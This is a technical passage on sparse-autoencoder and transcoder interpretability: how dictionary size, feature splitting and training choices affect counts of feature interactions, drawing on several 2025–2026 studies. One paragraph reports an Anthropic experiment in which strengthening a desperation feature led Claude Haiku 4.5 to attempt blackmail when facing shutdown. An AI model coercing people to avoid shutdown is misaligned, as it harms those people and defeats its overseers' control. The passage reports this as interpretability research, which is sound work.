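Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that fired on all of them. In larger dictionaries, the features tended to fire on fewer of the prompts. A single connection from a general "say during" feature to the output thus becomes several, each appearing in only some of the twelve graphs. The number of edges in any one graph need not change, but a list of the edges from all twelve would grow.

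Larger dictionaries also leave less of the graph to error nodes, so more of the output can be attributed to named features, although these gains shrink as the dictionaries grow. But the edges don't become more reliable. When the researchers disturbed a feature and compared the effects in the replacement model with those in the real model, the largest dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the changes several layers later, and worse still at predicting their size.

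The kind of dictionary also affects the number of connections. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer, although both had 10 million features. On a similar prompt, the separate transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer that write to all later layers. The graph with fewer edges is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the model may really use the chain, in which case the shorter graph hides it.

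These comparisons don't isolate dictionary size, because the number of active features (L0) also varied. In Haiku, the researchers raised the sparsity penalty for larger dictionaries, since L0 would otherwise have increased. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Layer TopK* that the effects of size and L0 can't be separated in such a series. Their method keeps exactly 360 features active per token across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. With L0 fixed, each doubling of the dictionary, from 8,192 to 16,384 and then to 32,768 features per layer, lowers the unexplained variance by about 11 per cent.

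Zhuo and colleagues compared graphs at only one dictionary size, but their results show that the number of active features can affect a graph's replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error node. A transcoder with 452 active features per token scored 0.589, slightly above one with 360 (0.577), even though it left more variance unexplained (32 per cent against 28). They attribute this to the larger number of active features, which gives the graph more paths that avoid the errors. 452 features form 58 per cent more pairs than 360. Their new method got the best score, 0.617, with 360 features, so a graph with more edges isn't necessarily more complete.

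### Two features for "green"

Merging features that look similar assumes that they have similar effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that fire on the word "green" and directly promote green-related tokens. Both features were active when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

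The difference showed up in their later connections, which the researchers ranked by TWERA. The feature that had shown no effect leads mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, as used in web pages. The other leads to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers therefore tested a prompt asking for the hexadecimal value of green, and suppressing the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

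Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature per group affected the answer to a given prompt. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5, it scored 0.457, hardly better than chance, when given only the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes barely helped (0.446), but adding the later connections instead of the tokens improved the score to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355. The test was small, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

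Similar features can also differ in effects that matter for safety. The researchers compared several features related to desperation in a test where an AI assistant has material for blackmail and learns that it will be shut down. Strengthening one of them led Claude Haiku 4.5 to attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. That feature's connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for talking about it.

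Merging the two "green" features into one family because they look alike would lower the count of connections, but the merged feature would appear to lead to both colour names and colour codes on every prompt. But as with the features for "the", the different connections of the two "green" features don't show whether they are basic units or compounds.

### The same count with different edges

If a graph described only the network, retraining the dictionary should produce the same graph. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this with SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of the small language model Pythia-70M. Six training runs had different random starting points, and two more shared a starting point but differed in data order. Each SAE had 16,384 features and kept the 32 highest-scoring ones active on each token.

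The full table of connections between the two layers has about 268 million entries in every run, and the part between active features has 32 × 32 = 1,024, so the counts are identical by design. To see whether the connections were also the same, Li tried to rebuild one run's table from another's and scored the result from 0 (no better than a table of zeros) to 1 (a perfect match). Pairing each feature with at most one feature from the other run scored 0.22, and writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other run scored 0.57. Only about a fifth of the feature directions had a good match in a single feature.

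The reason combinations work is simple algebra. Let D contain the directions in which the earlier features write, E the directions to which the later features respond, and J the rate at which the later activation vector changes with the earlier one. The table of connections is

W = E·J·D

Now let A and B be two dictionaries. If every direction in A is an exact combination of directions in B, so that D_A = D_B·M and E_A = N·E_B for some matrices M and N, then

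W_A = N·E_B·J·D_B·M = N·W_B·M

One table of connections then determines the other. Li notes that this holds for dictionaries of any two sizes, so the earlier point about the weights of compound features also applies to whole tables. However, the experiment compared runs of the same size, and even then the match was far from exact.

Limiting the graphs to active features, as is normal for attribution graphs, made the match worse. For the connections between one run's active features, Li obtained a score of 0.85 using all of the other run's features, but 0.47 using only that run's 32 active features. Most of the missing information was in features just below the cutoff for being active. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 per cent of the loss, while a random tenth recovered 11 per cent. Even the two runs with the same starting point lost 0.34 in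 this comparison, so changing the order of the training data was enough to change which edges a graph contains.

The same cutoff causes errors when a researcher uses a graph to predict the effect of an intervention. In five pairs of published SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. A graph drawn only for the originally active features leaves out those that become active. In one of these pairs, the graph's typical error was 74 per cent of the size of the true change in activations. When Li recalculated which features would be active after the intervention, the error fell to 12 per cent.

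Correcting the list of active features made predictions of the model's behaviour worse in a test of whether the model chooses the right verb form for its subject. The average error in predicting the change in the model's preference was 0.285 with the corrected activations and 0.146 with the original ones. Features that enter and leave can therefore change the graph considerably while the model's output changes much less. The problem is smaller in SAEs with plain ReLU, where an activation can rise gradually from zero. In the one such pair that Li tested, features that switched on or off made up only about 5 per cent of the change. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues have a separate threshold for each feature. Activations can jump at those thresholds too, but Li did not measure how often they do.

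## Does the growth ever stop, and does that fix a dictionary size?

In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the number of pairs active on one token levels off at roughly 900. Most other counts were still rising in the largest dictionaries anyone measured. If one of these stopped rising at some dictionary size, that size would be a natural place to count interactions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline. As the ruler gets shorter, it follows more bays and headlands, so the measured length keeps growing, possibly without limit.

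The comparison goes back to a 1967 paper by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. The measured length of the west coast of Britain grows by about 19 per cent each time the ruler is halved, so the coast has a definite growth rate even though it has no definite length. A growth exponent could describe interaction counts in the same way if it stayed the same under different tests. So far, the exponent for influential features in Gemma 2 2B has changed with both the threshold and L0.

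### Weighting features by their activation

Bereska and colleagues looked for a limit in the number of features, not interactions, but a limit on features would also limit the possible pairs. They do not simply count the features that fire. They first calculate each feature's share of all activation in a sample:

pᵢ = total activation of feature i / total activation of all features

The effective number of features is then

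F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₘ ln pₘ)

H is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, but shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give only about 2.6, so a feature that hardly ever fires adds almost nothing. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 features fire. The paper's text gives F as 5,600 for that layer, but a figure caption puts the peak at 10,000.

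The weighting reduces the influence of rare features, but splitting still increases F. If a feature with share p splits into k equally common children that fire on separate tokens, H rises by p·ln k, so F is multiplied by k^p. When every feature splits this way, F is multiplied by k, the same as a raw count. If F levels off as dictionaries grow, the cause must therefore be how the dictionaries were trained, because further splitting would have raised F.

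### Three parity tasks and 64 neurons

To see whether F levels off, Bereska and colleagues chose a task that limits the number of possible meaningful features. Each input has 12 data bits, four for each of three tasks, and three numbers that indicate which task applies. The network must say whether the sum of the four relevant bits is odd or even. The answer is a joint effect by design, because any three of the four bits give no information about it. There are 3 × 16 = 48 combinations of a task and the values of its four bits.

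The network has one hidden layer of 64 neurons. The researchers trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 features, or 0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons, with the sparsity penalty λ set to 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. F levels off as the dictionary grows when λ is 0.1 or more, but keeps growing over the whole range when λ is 0.01. A penalty of 10 suppresses the features entirely, so the evidence for a plateau comes from penalties of 0.1 and 1.

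Bereska and colleagues conclude that the plateau at a penalty of 0.1 reflects the network's own structure and that the growth at 0.01 comes from splitting single features into spurious parts. But the network is the same in both cases. The results at 0.01 show no plateau, and the experiment gives no independent reason to call 0.1 the right penalty.

The effect of a penalty of 0.1 also depends on the scale of the network's activations. If all activations are multiplied by c, the squared error grows by c² and the penalty term by c, so training with penalty λ on the larger activations is equivalent to training with λ/c on the original ones. For example, multiplying the first layer's weights and constants in the parity network by ten and dividing the second layer's weights by ten makes the hidden activations ten times larger without changing the network's answers. A penalty of 0.1 on this version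 is equivalent to 0.01 on the original, so the plateau should disappear over the tested range. Rescaling activations to a standard size before training would avoid this, but the plateau would then depend on the size chosen.

It is less clear how the penalty produces the plateau. If a detail of strength a needs its own feature, the loss is lowest at an activation of a − λ/2, and a detail weaker than λ/2 gets no feature. The penalty then works like the ruler, with a limit of 0.05 at λ = 0.1 and 0.005 at λ = 0.01. This can't be the whole explanation, because a narrow child can also replace its parent instead of correcting it, which often lowers the penalty. The encoder and decoder in this experiment share their weights, which can reduce absorption and may have helped to keep F down.

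In a separate test on toy networks with known features, the measure closely followed the true amount of compression (a correlation of 0.94) but did worse with very large dictionaries, where features split. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks analysed with the same settings, not as an absolute count. That is a sensible use, and it needs a fixed dictionary size but not a correct one. Language has no known limit like the 48 cases of the parity task, so a plateau is much less likely there.

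### Features that lie on a curve

Splitting may also continue if a concept occupies a curve or surface in activation space instead of a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show several examples from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, including temperatures, ages, colours and days of the week, which form a ring. When they moved the activations gradually from the centre of "Wednesday" to the centre of "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model uses the positions in between.

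A dictionary can represent a ring with a few features that span its plane, or it can tile the ring with many features that each cover a short arc. On a ring of radius 1, four features along the two axes (one for each positive and negative direction) have activations that add up to 1.27 on average. With very many tiles, a single feature pointing in the right direction has an activation close to 1. Tiling therefore lowers the sparsity penalty by up to about 21 per cent, and each additional tile lowers it slightly more.

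Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when this gain would use up a large dictionary. In their model, the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n features is proportional to 1/n^β. A small β means that extra tiles keep helping for a long time. Training places each new feature where it lowers the total loss most, so in the best allocation the number of features for concept i is proportional to

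1/i^γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, the most common concepts take a fixed share of all features, and the number of concepts found grows only as

m^((1+β)/(1+α))

In one simulation, only the most common concept is a surface, and each of the others needs a single feature. When β is much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million features captures just 3 million concepts, and nearly all its remaining features tile the surface.

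The model does not include interactions, but its allocation of features to concepts clearly affects their count. If α = 0.5, β = 0.05 and every concept is a surface, the most common concept gets about a third of all features and the second about an eighth. In a dictionary of a million features, more than 40 billion pairs then join a tile of the first surface to a tile of the second, about 9 per cent of all possible pairs. The number of these pairs grows as the square of dictionary size, while the number of pairs of different concepts grows more slowly, with an exponent of 1.4. Most of the growth in such a count would therefore come from covering the same few surfaces with more tiles.

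Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries behave like this. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 features. But when the distance from the centre also varied, as it would if a concept can be strongly or weakly present, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension. The flat boundary of a standard SAE feature probably explains this. A boundary that cuts off a short arc of one ring cuts off a longer arc of a larger ring and may miss a smaller one.

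Their estimate of α is also uncertain. In two published Gemma dictionaries, firing frequency falls as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. In their formula, however, this exponent is 1 + α, so α would be negative and tiling would be harmless. The measurement covers only ranks 100 to 10,000, and the curve may be steeper past that range. In a Gemma 2 2B layer, they found few features with an almost identical neighbour, whereas heavy tiling would produce many.

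Bhalla and colleagues find that trained dictionaries mix the two solutions. Some parts of a surface get more tiles than they need, while several overlapping features cover other parts. We therefore learn little about a surface by counting the features on it.

### Seven days and 49 pairs

The smallest GPT-2 dictionary has one feature for weekdays. In the dictionary of 49,152 features, this feature has split into features for single days and some that fire on several days. The original feature's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions.

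Suppose a model with such features has to answer questions like "What day is three days after Friday?" The starting day a and the offset b each have seven values, so one pair of broad features becomes 49 pairs of narrow ones. Place the days evenly around a circle, so that each step is 360/7 degrees, or about 51 degrees, and write a, b and c for the angles of the day, the offset and a possible answer. A simple score for the answer is

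cos(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the correct day. If the score is zero whenever the day or the offset is missing, all 49 pairs have a non-additive interaction for any given answer. The values are 1, 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, depending on how far the answer is from the correct day.

The 49 values are not independent, however. For a fixed c,

cos(a + b − c) = cos a · cos(b − c) − sin a · sin(b − c)

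The table is the sum of two products, each a number for the day times a number for the offset, so it has rank 2. The rank stays 2 if the circle has more tiles, as it might for a continuous quantity such as the time of day.

| Tiles on each circle | Possible pairs | Pairs with an effect above 0.5 in size | Products needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 49 | 35 | 2 |
| 14 | 196 | 140 | 2 |
| 28 | 784 | 504 | 2 |
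| 70 | 4,900 | 3,220 | 2 |

The computation is the same in every row, but a researcher who counted pairs would find a growth exponent close to 2 and might conclude that every new feature brings new interactions. The tables for all seven answers have 343 entries in total but need only four products, since cos a and sin a are each multiplied by cos b and sin b.

The short description depends on the score being smooth. If the model gave the correct day a score of 1 and every other day 0, only seven of the 49 pairs would have an effect for a given answer, but the table would need seven products. The smooth score has more interacting pairs but a simpler table. Days of the week, unlike times of day, have a natural stopping point, because people don't talk about anything between Wednesday and Thursday. Beyond seven features, a dictionary could split the days only by context, such as "Monday" in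 news reports.

Another option is to treat the whole ring as one unit. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) train dictionaries of blocks. The directions in a block switch on and off together, and their values give a position inside the block. On artificial data made from known curves and surfaces, the blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in each curve or surface, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary SAE. With such a dictionary, the day and the offset would each be a block, and the one interaction between them would be a small table instead of a single number.

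### The shortest description

Growth does not reliably stop by itself, so researchers need another reason to prefer a size. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose minimum description length, which means choosing the size that gives the shortest description in bits. In their example of two on-off concepts, whether to add a feature for both together depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each concept is present on 25 per cent of inputs and both are present on 12 per cent, separate features give the shorter description and their interaction remains a pair. At 13 per cent, a feature for both gives the shorter description and the pair disappears. A slightly different corpus can therefore change the interaction count even though the network has not changed.

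Their procedure for choosing a size starts with a tolerance, the largest reconstruction error the researcher will accept. They train dictionaries of different sizes to that error, round the activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and choose the dictionary with the shortest description. When they tried this on images of handwritten digits, the narrow dictionaries had features for dots and small fragments, and the widest had features that looked like whole digits from the training data. The dictionary with the shortest description was between these sizes and had features for pen strokes that several digits share. This is a good result because people also find strokes the most natural parts of a digit.

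The tolerance decides a great deal, however. Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a rough upper limit for the number of bits per token,

L0 × (B + log₂ m)

where B is the number of bits for each activation, about 7 for GPT-2. Applied to the eight GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the limit rises at every step, from 584 bits at 768 features to 1,035 at 98,304. Without a tolerance, the smallest dictionary would always win. With one, the winner is the smallest dictionary that meets it.

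| Largest error allowed | Dictionary chosen | Bits per token | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3,072 | 788 | 4.72 million |
| 1.5 | 12,288 | 904 | 75.5 million |
| 1.2 | 98,304 | 1,035 | 4.83 billion |

In this illustration, lowering the permitted error from 2.0 to 1.2 increases the number of possible pairs about a thousandfold, so the choice of permitted error can directly determine the count. A proper comparison would also vary the sparsity penalty at each dictionary size.

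The result also depends on which kinds of description are allowed. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a code can save bits by sending "bird" only after "animal". If 25 per cent of inputs contain an animal and 5 per cent a bird, this takes 0.992 bits per input, while separate features for birds and other animals take 1.008. Ordinary SAE training would still favor the separate features because fewer are active at once. In an image model, Fel and colleagues found that blocks give shorter descriptions than single directions, and that the concepts they recover typically have two to four dimensions. Minimum description length therefore fixes an interaction count only after someone has chosen the tolerance, the data and the type of dictionary. It is still a convention, but a better one than picking a round number of features, because each choice has a stated purpose.

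### Keeping the broad features

If no single size is right, a dictionary could contain several. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the features and require the first m₁ to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full size. The training loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors at all these sizes. Early features have to stay general because they must also reconstruct the activations without the later ones.

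Nested training makes reconstruction slightly worse but greatly reduces absorption, where, for example, a feature for female words stops firing on "Lily". In a toy model with known parent and child features, nested training recovered the true features, while an ordinary SAE did not.

This could slow the growth of an interaction count considerably. Suppose two parents have three children each, and each of the nine pairs made of one child from each parent has a joint effect of 10. An ordinary dictionary that has replaced the parents with their children contains nine interactions. A nested dictionary that keeps the parents needs only one interaction, between the parents, because the children add nothing to it. If one of the nine pairs has an effect of 12 instead, the nested dictionary needs a second interaction, of size 2, for that pair.

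But this result assumes that the parents' interaction is exactly 10. If the parents represent the average of their children, as the weekday feature nearly does, their interaction is 10.2. All nine pairs of children then need a correction, −0.2 for eight of them and +1.8 for the ninth, so the count rises to ten. With a threshold of 1, the count would be two again.

The researcher also chooses the nested sizes, either as a fixed list or as a probability distribution from which training draws new sizes for every batch. Whether "female words" is a separate feature may depend on whether one of those sizes is small enough to require it. Nesting gives a count for each level instead of one count for the network. It makes these counts easier to compare because the larger levels include the features of the smaller ones.

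### Features that every training run finds

A third proposal is to trust only features that reappear when training is repeated with different random seeds. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond SAEs* on artificial data with 3,072 to 12,288 known directions. Agreement between runs correlated strongly (0.90) with how well a method had recovered those directions, though they note that agreement alone does not prove recovery.

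They also propose a training method that optimises the feature activations for each input step by step instead of using an encoder. With this method, a dictionary of 12,288 features for the image model CLIP contains about 9,000 features with a similarity above 0.7 between runs, compared with about 4,000 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. These consistent features would form about 40 million possible pairs with the new method and 8 million with the ordinary SAE, although both describe the same CLIP activations.

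Consistency doesn't determine a dictionary size either. The number of consistent features the new method found kept growing as the dictionaries grew. A feature for golden retrievers in its dictionary of 3,072 corresponds to six in the dictionary of 12,288, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. Ordinary SAEs had an almost identical retriever feature at both sizes. The larger dictionaries also had about four times as many active features per input, so dictionary size may not be the only cause. If both the broad feature and its six narrower counterparts are consistent, consistency gives no reason to prefer one size.

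The criterion can fail in both directions. Compound features can be just as reproducible as basic ones. On a smooth ring, two runs may place their tiles at different positions and do equally well, so few individual features match. The ring would then be real and reproducible, but the pairs of tiles would not be. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such differences in placement explain some of the disagreement between runs.

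Even two researchers with the same dictionary may not agree on which pairs are active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that several sparse combinations can represent the same activation equally well. For example, if a dictionary contains the directions u, v and u + v, the activation 2u + v can be written as 2(u) + v, with u and v active, or as u + (u + v), with u and u + v active. Both use two features, so a limit on the number of active features does not rule out either one. Checking for consistency between seeds helps discard features that depend on chance and can make a count at a given size more trustworthy, but it does not determine which dictionary size to use.

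### Choosing the size for a task

That leaves the advice from Leask and colleagues to choose a size that suits the task. Researchers usually do this by training several dictionaries and testing each one, which takes a lot of compute. Bussmann and colleagues note that larger dictionaries often do worse on practical tasks despite their lower reconstruction error.

In the weekday example, someone who only wants to know whether a text mentions a date needs one weekday feature. Someone who wants to predict the model's answer to "three days after Friday" needs to tell the days apart, and can use either 49 pairs of features or two products of coordinates. The task determines how much detail the explanation needs, but not which of these two forms it should take. A count chosen this way is a convention, but it can still be useful because two researchers who agree on the task, the permitted error and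 the type of dictionary can check each other's number.

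## Do joint effects of features depend on the choice of features?

Once a dictionary is chosen, researchers still have to find out which of its features have joint effects on the network. Ma and colleagues tested this in several language models by removing features and measuring how far the effect on the output departed from the sum of their separate effects. They then mixed the same features into new ones and repeated the test to see whether the amount of interaction stayed the same.

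### 384 versions of a prompt

The main experiments cover Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks. In the agreement task, the prompt stops just before a verb, and the output is how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the wrong one. Other tasks involve copying a name, recalling a fact or comparing numbers.

On each prompt, keeping 384 random subsets of the 16 most active features gives 384 outputs. The researchers fit two formulas to 256 of them. The first-order formula has a constant and one effect per feature, and the pairwise formula adds the 120 pairs. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in the other 128 outputs that a formula fails to predict:

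residual = average squared error / variance of the output

A residual of 0 means perfect prediction, and a residual of 1 means the formula predicts no better than the average does. In the toy network of negation and praise, the four scores (0, 0, 1.0 and −0.3) have a variance of 0.242. The best first-order formula misses each of them by 0.325, so its average squared error is 0.106 and the residual is 0.44.

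Ma and colleagues prove that, with unlimited subsets, the residual depends only on the interactions that the formula leaves out. For a formula of order r, it equals

(1/V) · sum of I(S)² / 4^|S| over all sets S with more than r features

Here V is the variance of the output and |S| is the number of features in the set S. I(S) is the joint effect of those features, averaged over all the ways of keeping or removing the other features. In the toy network, the only interaction is −1.3, and 1.3²/16 is 0.106, the same as the error above.

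The residual measures the total strength of the interactions, not their number. One pair with a joint effect of 1 contributes as much as 100 pairs with a joint effect of 0.1. A network with a small residual could therefore have many weak interactions.

### Mostly sums, with some pairs

The median first-order residual was above zero in all 57 combinations. This alone is not very informative, because a squared error can't be negative and any slight nonlinearity makes it positive. At one fairly late layer in each of the three main models, the medians range from 0.015 to 0.082, so adding up the separate effects explains about 92 to 98 per cent of the variation.

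Pairs account for much of what the first-order formula misses. Ma and colleagues also measured how well each formula ranks the held-out subsets by their output, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The average over 18 combinations of model and task rose from 0.9782 with the first-order formula to 0.9959 with the pairwise one. To check that the improvement didn't come only from having more coefficients, they replaced the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples. The formula with pairs ranked the subsets better in every combination.

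The pairwise residuals in the paper probably overstate what pairs leave unexplained. The fit estimates 137 coefficients from only 256 results, so part of its error on new subsets comes from imprecise coefficients. Under a standard approximation for least squares, fitting to n results inflates the error by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − 138). Ma and colleagues report the residual for four values of n, so we can check this.

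| Subsets used for fitting | Pairwise residual | Inflation factor | Residual after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.0307 | 7.23 | 0.0042 |
| 192 | 0.0152 | 3.54 | 0.0043 |
| 224 | 0.0110 | 2.59 | 0.0043 |
| 256 | 0.0092 | 2.16 | 0.0042 |

The corrected values are almost constant, so interactions among three or more features probably account for only about 0.4 per cent of the variation in these tests. This gives some support for considering only pairwise interactions, at least for the 16 most active features and for outputs as simple as a preference between two words.

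Joint effects were much larger when the researchers added features instead of removing them. They took 16 published directions for steering Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. The first-order residual for accuracy was 0.64, and including pairwise terms reduced it only to 0.39. When they analysed the 14 subjects separately, with 100 questions each, the pairwise formula had a higher residual than the first-order one for five of them.

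Several differences could explain the larger residual. Steering pushes the model towards activations that the text did not produce, and it acts on many layers at once. Accuracy changes only when the model changes its answer. The strength of an intervention also matters, since removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the first-order residual in eight of nine combinations.

### Mixing the same sixteen features

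The rotation test asks whether these results depend on using learned features. Let the columns of a matrix D be the contributions of the 16 features to the activation vector. Ma and colleagues replace them with

D′ = D·Q

where Q is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) whose rows each add up to 1. Every new column is a mixture of the 16 contributions. The mixtures cover the same part of activation space and have the same total, and the rest of the activation and the network stay fixed. The researchers then keep and remove the mixtures as if they were features.

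Mixing can create interactions where there were none. Suppose there are three features with strengths of 0 or 1, and the output is the square of the first one's strength. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, keeping the first feature always adds 1 to the output and the residual is zero. One permitted Q makes three mixtures, each with −1/3 of one feature and 2/3 of each of the others. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are 1 for a mixture that stays and 0 for one that goes, the first feature's strength is

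−s₁/3 + 2s₂/3 + 2s₃/3

Squaring this gives the products s₁s₂, s₁s₃ and s₂s₃, with coefficients of −4/9, −4/9 and 8/9. All three pairs now interact and the first-order residual is 0.23, although the output is still the same function of the activation.

In the real models, the learned features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons, but the margin varied widely. The table shows five of the comparisons.

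| Model and task | Learned features | Mixtures | Prompts on which learned features did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma, recalling facts | 0.0556 | 0.0943 | 92% |
| Gemma, indirect objects | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

The amount of interaction therefore depends on the choice of features as well as on the network and the activation. For Mistral on agreement, the same 16 contributions show more than five times as much interaction after mixing. But the learned features aren't an arbitrary choice, because their effects are closer to additive than those of the mixed directions, even though the method that found them used no information about the later layers.

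Over random subsets, the activation has the same average and the same spread in every direction before and after mixing, so the mixtures don't disturb the network more overall. The comparison is fair in that respect, but mixtures can produce unusual activations. In the example, keeping only the second and third mixtures gives the first feature a strength of 4/3, and keeping only the first gives it −1/3, a negative strength that no SAE feature can have. Some of the advantage of learned features may come from keeping the network closer to activations that normally occur in it.

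Random mixtures are also a weak baseline. A dictionary of a different size would give another set of sensible features, and the rotation test doesn't show which set would have the lower residual.

The residual also depends on the layer. In Mistral, the residual for copying fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. Across three models and three tasks, the residual fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons, and the residual for random mixtures also fell in eight of nine. A likely reason is that less computation remains after a late layer, so effects have less opportunity to combine.

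### Sixteen features from a larger dictionary

Ma and colleagues also compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, but they were testing reconstruction quality. On individual prompts, the first-order residual was a better predictor than reconstruction error of how often the first-order formula got the direction of a change wrong. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the six dictionaries. The collection they come from offers several sizes and several values of L0 at that layer, so even a clear difference between the six could not be attributed to size.

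Comparing the three main models doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because any such effect would be mixed up with differences between the models. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) lists dictionaries from the same collections, with 65,536 features for Gemma-3 4B and Mistral-7B and 32,768 for Llama-3.1 8B.

If someone ran the test at several dictionary sizes, always selecting 16 features would complicate the comparison. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, 16 features would be 45 per cent of those active on an average token at the smallest size and 36 per cent at the largest. The number of features selected also affects the residual. When Ma and colleagues selected 20 features instead of 6 in Gemma-3 1B, the first-order residual rose from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying.

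Even with the number of features fixed, the residual could move either way as the dictionary grows:

- After clean splitting, one child takes the parent's place on each prompt and makes the same contribution. The residual stays the same, even if a list of interacting pairs compiled over many prompts grows with the square of dictionary size.
- If a composed feature replaces two interacting ones, their joint effect becomes part of a single effect. For "blue" and "square", with effects of 1, 2 and 7 together, the residual falls from 0.14 to 0. A weaker feature then moves up into the list of 16 and may bring interactions of its own.
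- If one feature becomes two that fire together at half strength, the residual can rise. When the output is the square of their total strength, it goes from 0 to 0.11, because the curve that belonged to one feature is now a joint effect of two.

A fairer comparison would remove the same content from the activation at both dictionary sizes, for example by treating each matched family as one feature. It would also need many prompts, because the set of active features changes with the wording. Mei and Ma compared 1,000 prompts with altered versions in 27 dictionaries. When they added an irrelevant sentence at the start, on average only 38 per cent of the features active on either version were active on both. When they replaced a minor word, the overlap was 78 per cent. Rewording a request can therefore change the list of 16 features, and of interacting pairs, even with the same dictionary.

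### Pairs inside the decoder

In all these tests the SAE itself is additive, because its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, allow features to combine there as well. Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company its own feature, or it can add a "star" feature to a "coffee" feature, but the sum looks the same when a text merely mentions stars and coffee together. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds terms for pairs and triples to the decoder:

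x̂ = b + linear part + λ₂·(pair part) + λ₃·(triple part)

The training process learns λ₂ and λ₃, and if both are zero the result is an ordinary SAE.

A separate direction for every pair would be far too expensive. The dictionaries have 16,384 features, which form 134 million pairs, and GPT-2 Small would need 768 numbers for each. PolySAE instead uses a small number of shared modes, 64 for GPT-2 and 128 for the larger models. Each feature i has a weight uᵢᵣ on each mode r, and each mode has an output direction cᵣ. The pair part is

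sum over r of (u₁ᵣf₁ + u₂ᵣf₂ + … + uₘᵣfₘ)² · cᵣ

Squaring the bracket produces a product fᵢfⱼ for every pair of active features, and the direction of each product is the sum of 2uᵢᵣuⱼᵣcᵣ over all modes r. The square also contains terms such as fᵢ², which make a single feature's effect nonlinear but aren't interactions between features. The triple part uses cubes in the same way. These additions increase the size of the GPT-2 autoencoder by only about 3 per cent.

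Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE on four language models with three SAE designs, always with 64 active features. They tested the features by using only the most relevant one to classify texts, for instance by language or topic. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved in all 12 combinations. The gains averaged about 8 points, ranging from 0.7 for one Gemma dictionary to 12.3 for two others.

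Reconstruction did not improve in the same way. The error was higher than for an ordinary SAE in seven of the 12 combinations, lower in three and the same in two. If the activations contained a lot of structure that only products of features can express, adding those products should have reduced the error. Training may have failed to find the better solution, but these results are only weak evidence that the activations need pair terms. The published ablations start from a decoder that already has pair terms, so they don't show how much of the gain in classification comes from the interactions and how much from other changes to the decoder, such as requiring the modes to be perpendicular.

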